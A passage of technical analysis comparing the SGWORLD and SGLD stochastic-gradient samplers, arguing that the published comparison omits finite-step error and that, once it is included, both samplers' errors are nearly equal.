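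SGWORLD, a variant by Adhikari and colleagues, applies the same idea to shuffled data. It runs one shuffled epoch of plain SGD, adds Gaussian noise of variance 2ηn, and then adds a correction that cancels the shift in the effective loss. The diffusion matrix for the epoch is ηnI + D̂. Because D̂ is proportional to η⁴, the minibatch noise causes a relative error of only order η³ and a divergence from the posterior of order η⁶. Halving the learning rate would reduce the divergence by a factor of 64, compared with 4 for SGLD.

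The comparison used a three-parameter linear version of the regression problem, whose posterior is known exactly. SGWORLD's divergence followed the η⁶ law and was orders of magnitude below SGLD's at small η. Without the correction, SGWORLD was only slightly better than SGLD, because the shift in the centre cancelled most of the gain from the smaller fluctuations.

The comparison has a serious gap. Adhikari and colleagues did not run the samplers to obtain these curves. They solved an equation for the covariance that includes the variation of D with θ but treats time as continuous, so it omits the error from taking finite steps. For SGLD this error is small, since each step has size η. In SGWORLD, the correction turns the whole epoch into approximately one step of size ηn:

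δ′ = (1 − ηnh)δ + √(2ηn) z

The stationary variance of this rule is (1/h)/(1 − ηnh/2), while the posterior variance is 1/h. The relative error is therefore about ηnh/2, which is of order η, not η³.

In this test problem, the error from finite steps, which the published calculation for SGWORLD omits, is about as large as the error that SGWORLD removes. If the residuals have the variance that the model assumes, VVᵀ is approximately H, and the minibatch noise in SGLD also adds a relative error of ηnh/2. With η = 10⁻⁷, n = 20 and h = 20,000, both algorithms overestimate the variance by about 2%. The published calculation includes only SGWORLD's minibatch error, about 3 parts in a million. With finite steps included, the divergences of both algorithms fall as η² and are nearly equal.

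SGWORLD should still have an advantage when a model fits poorly, because the gradients of individual examples then vary more than the curvature implies. That adds to SGLD's error but barely affects SGWORLD's. Testing this would require sampled chains. On a large network, it would also require an efficient way to calculate the correction, which involves the slope of the gradient variance across examples. Adhikari and colleagues list finding an efficient method as an open practical problem.
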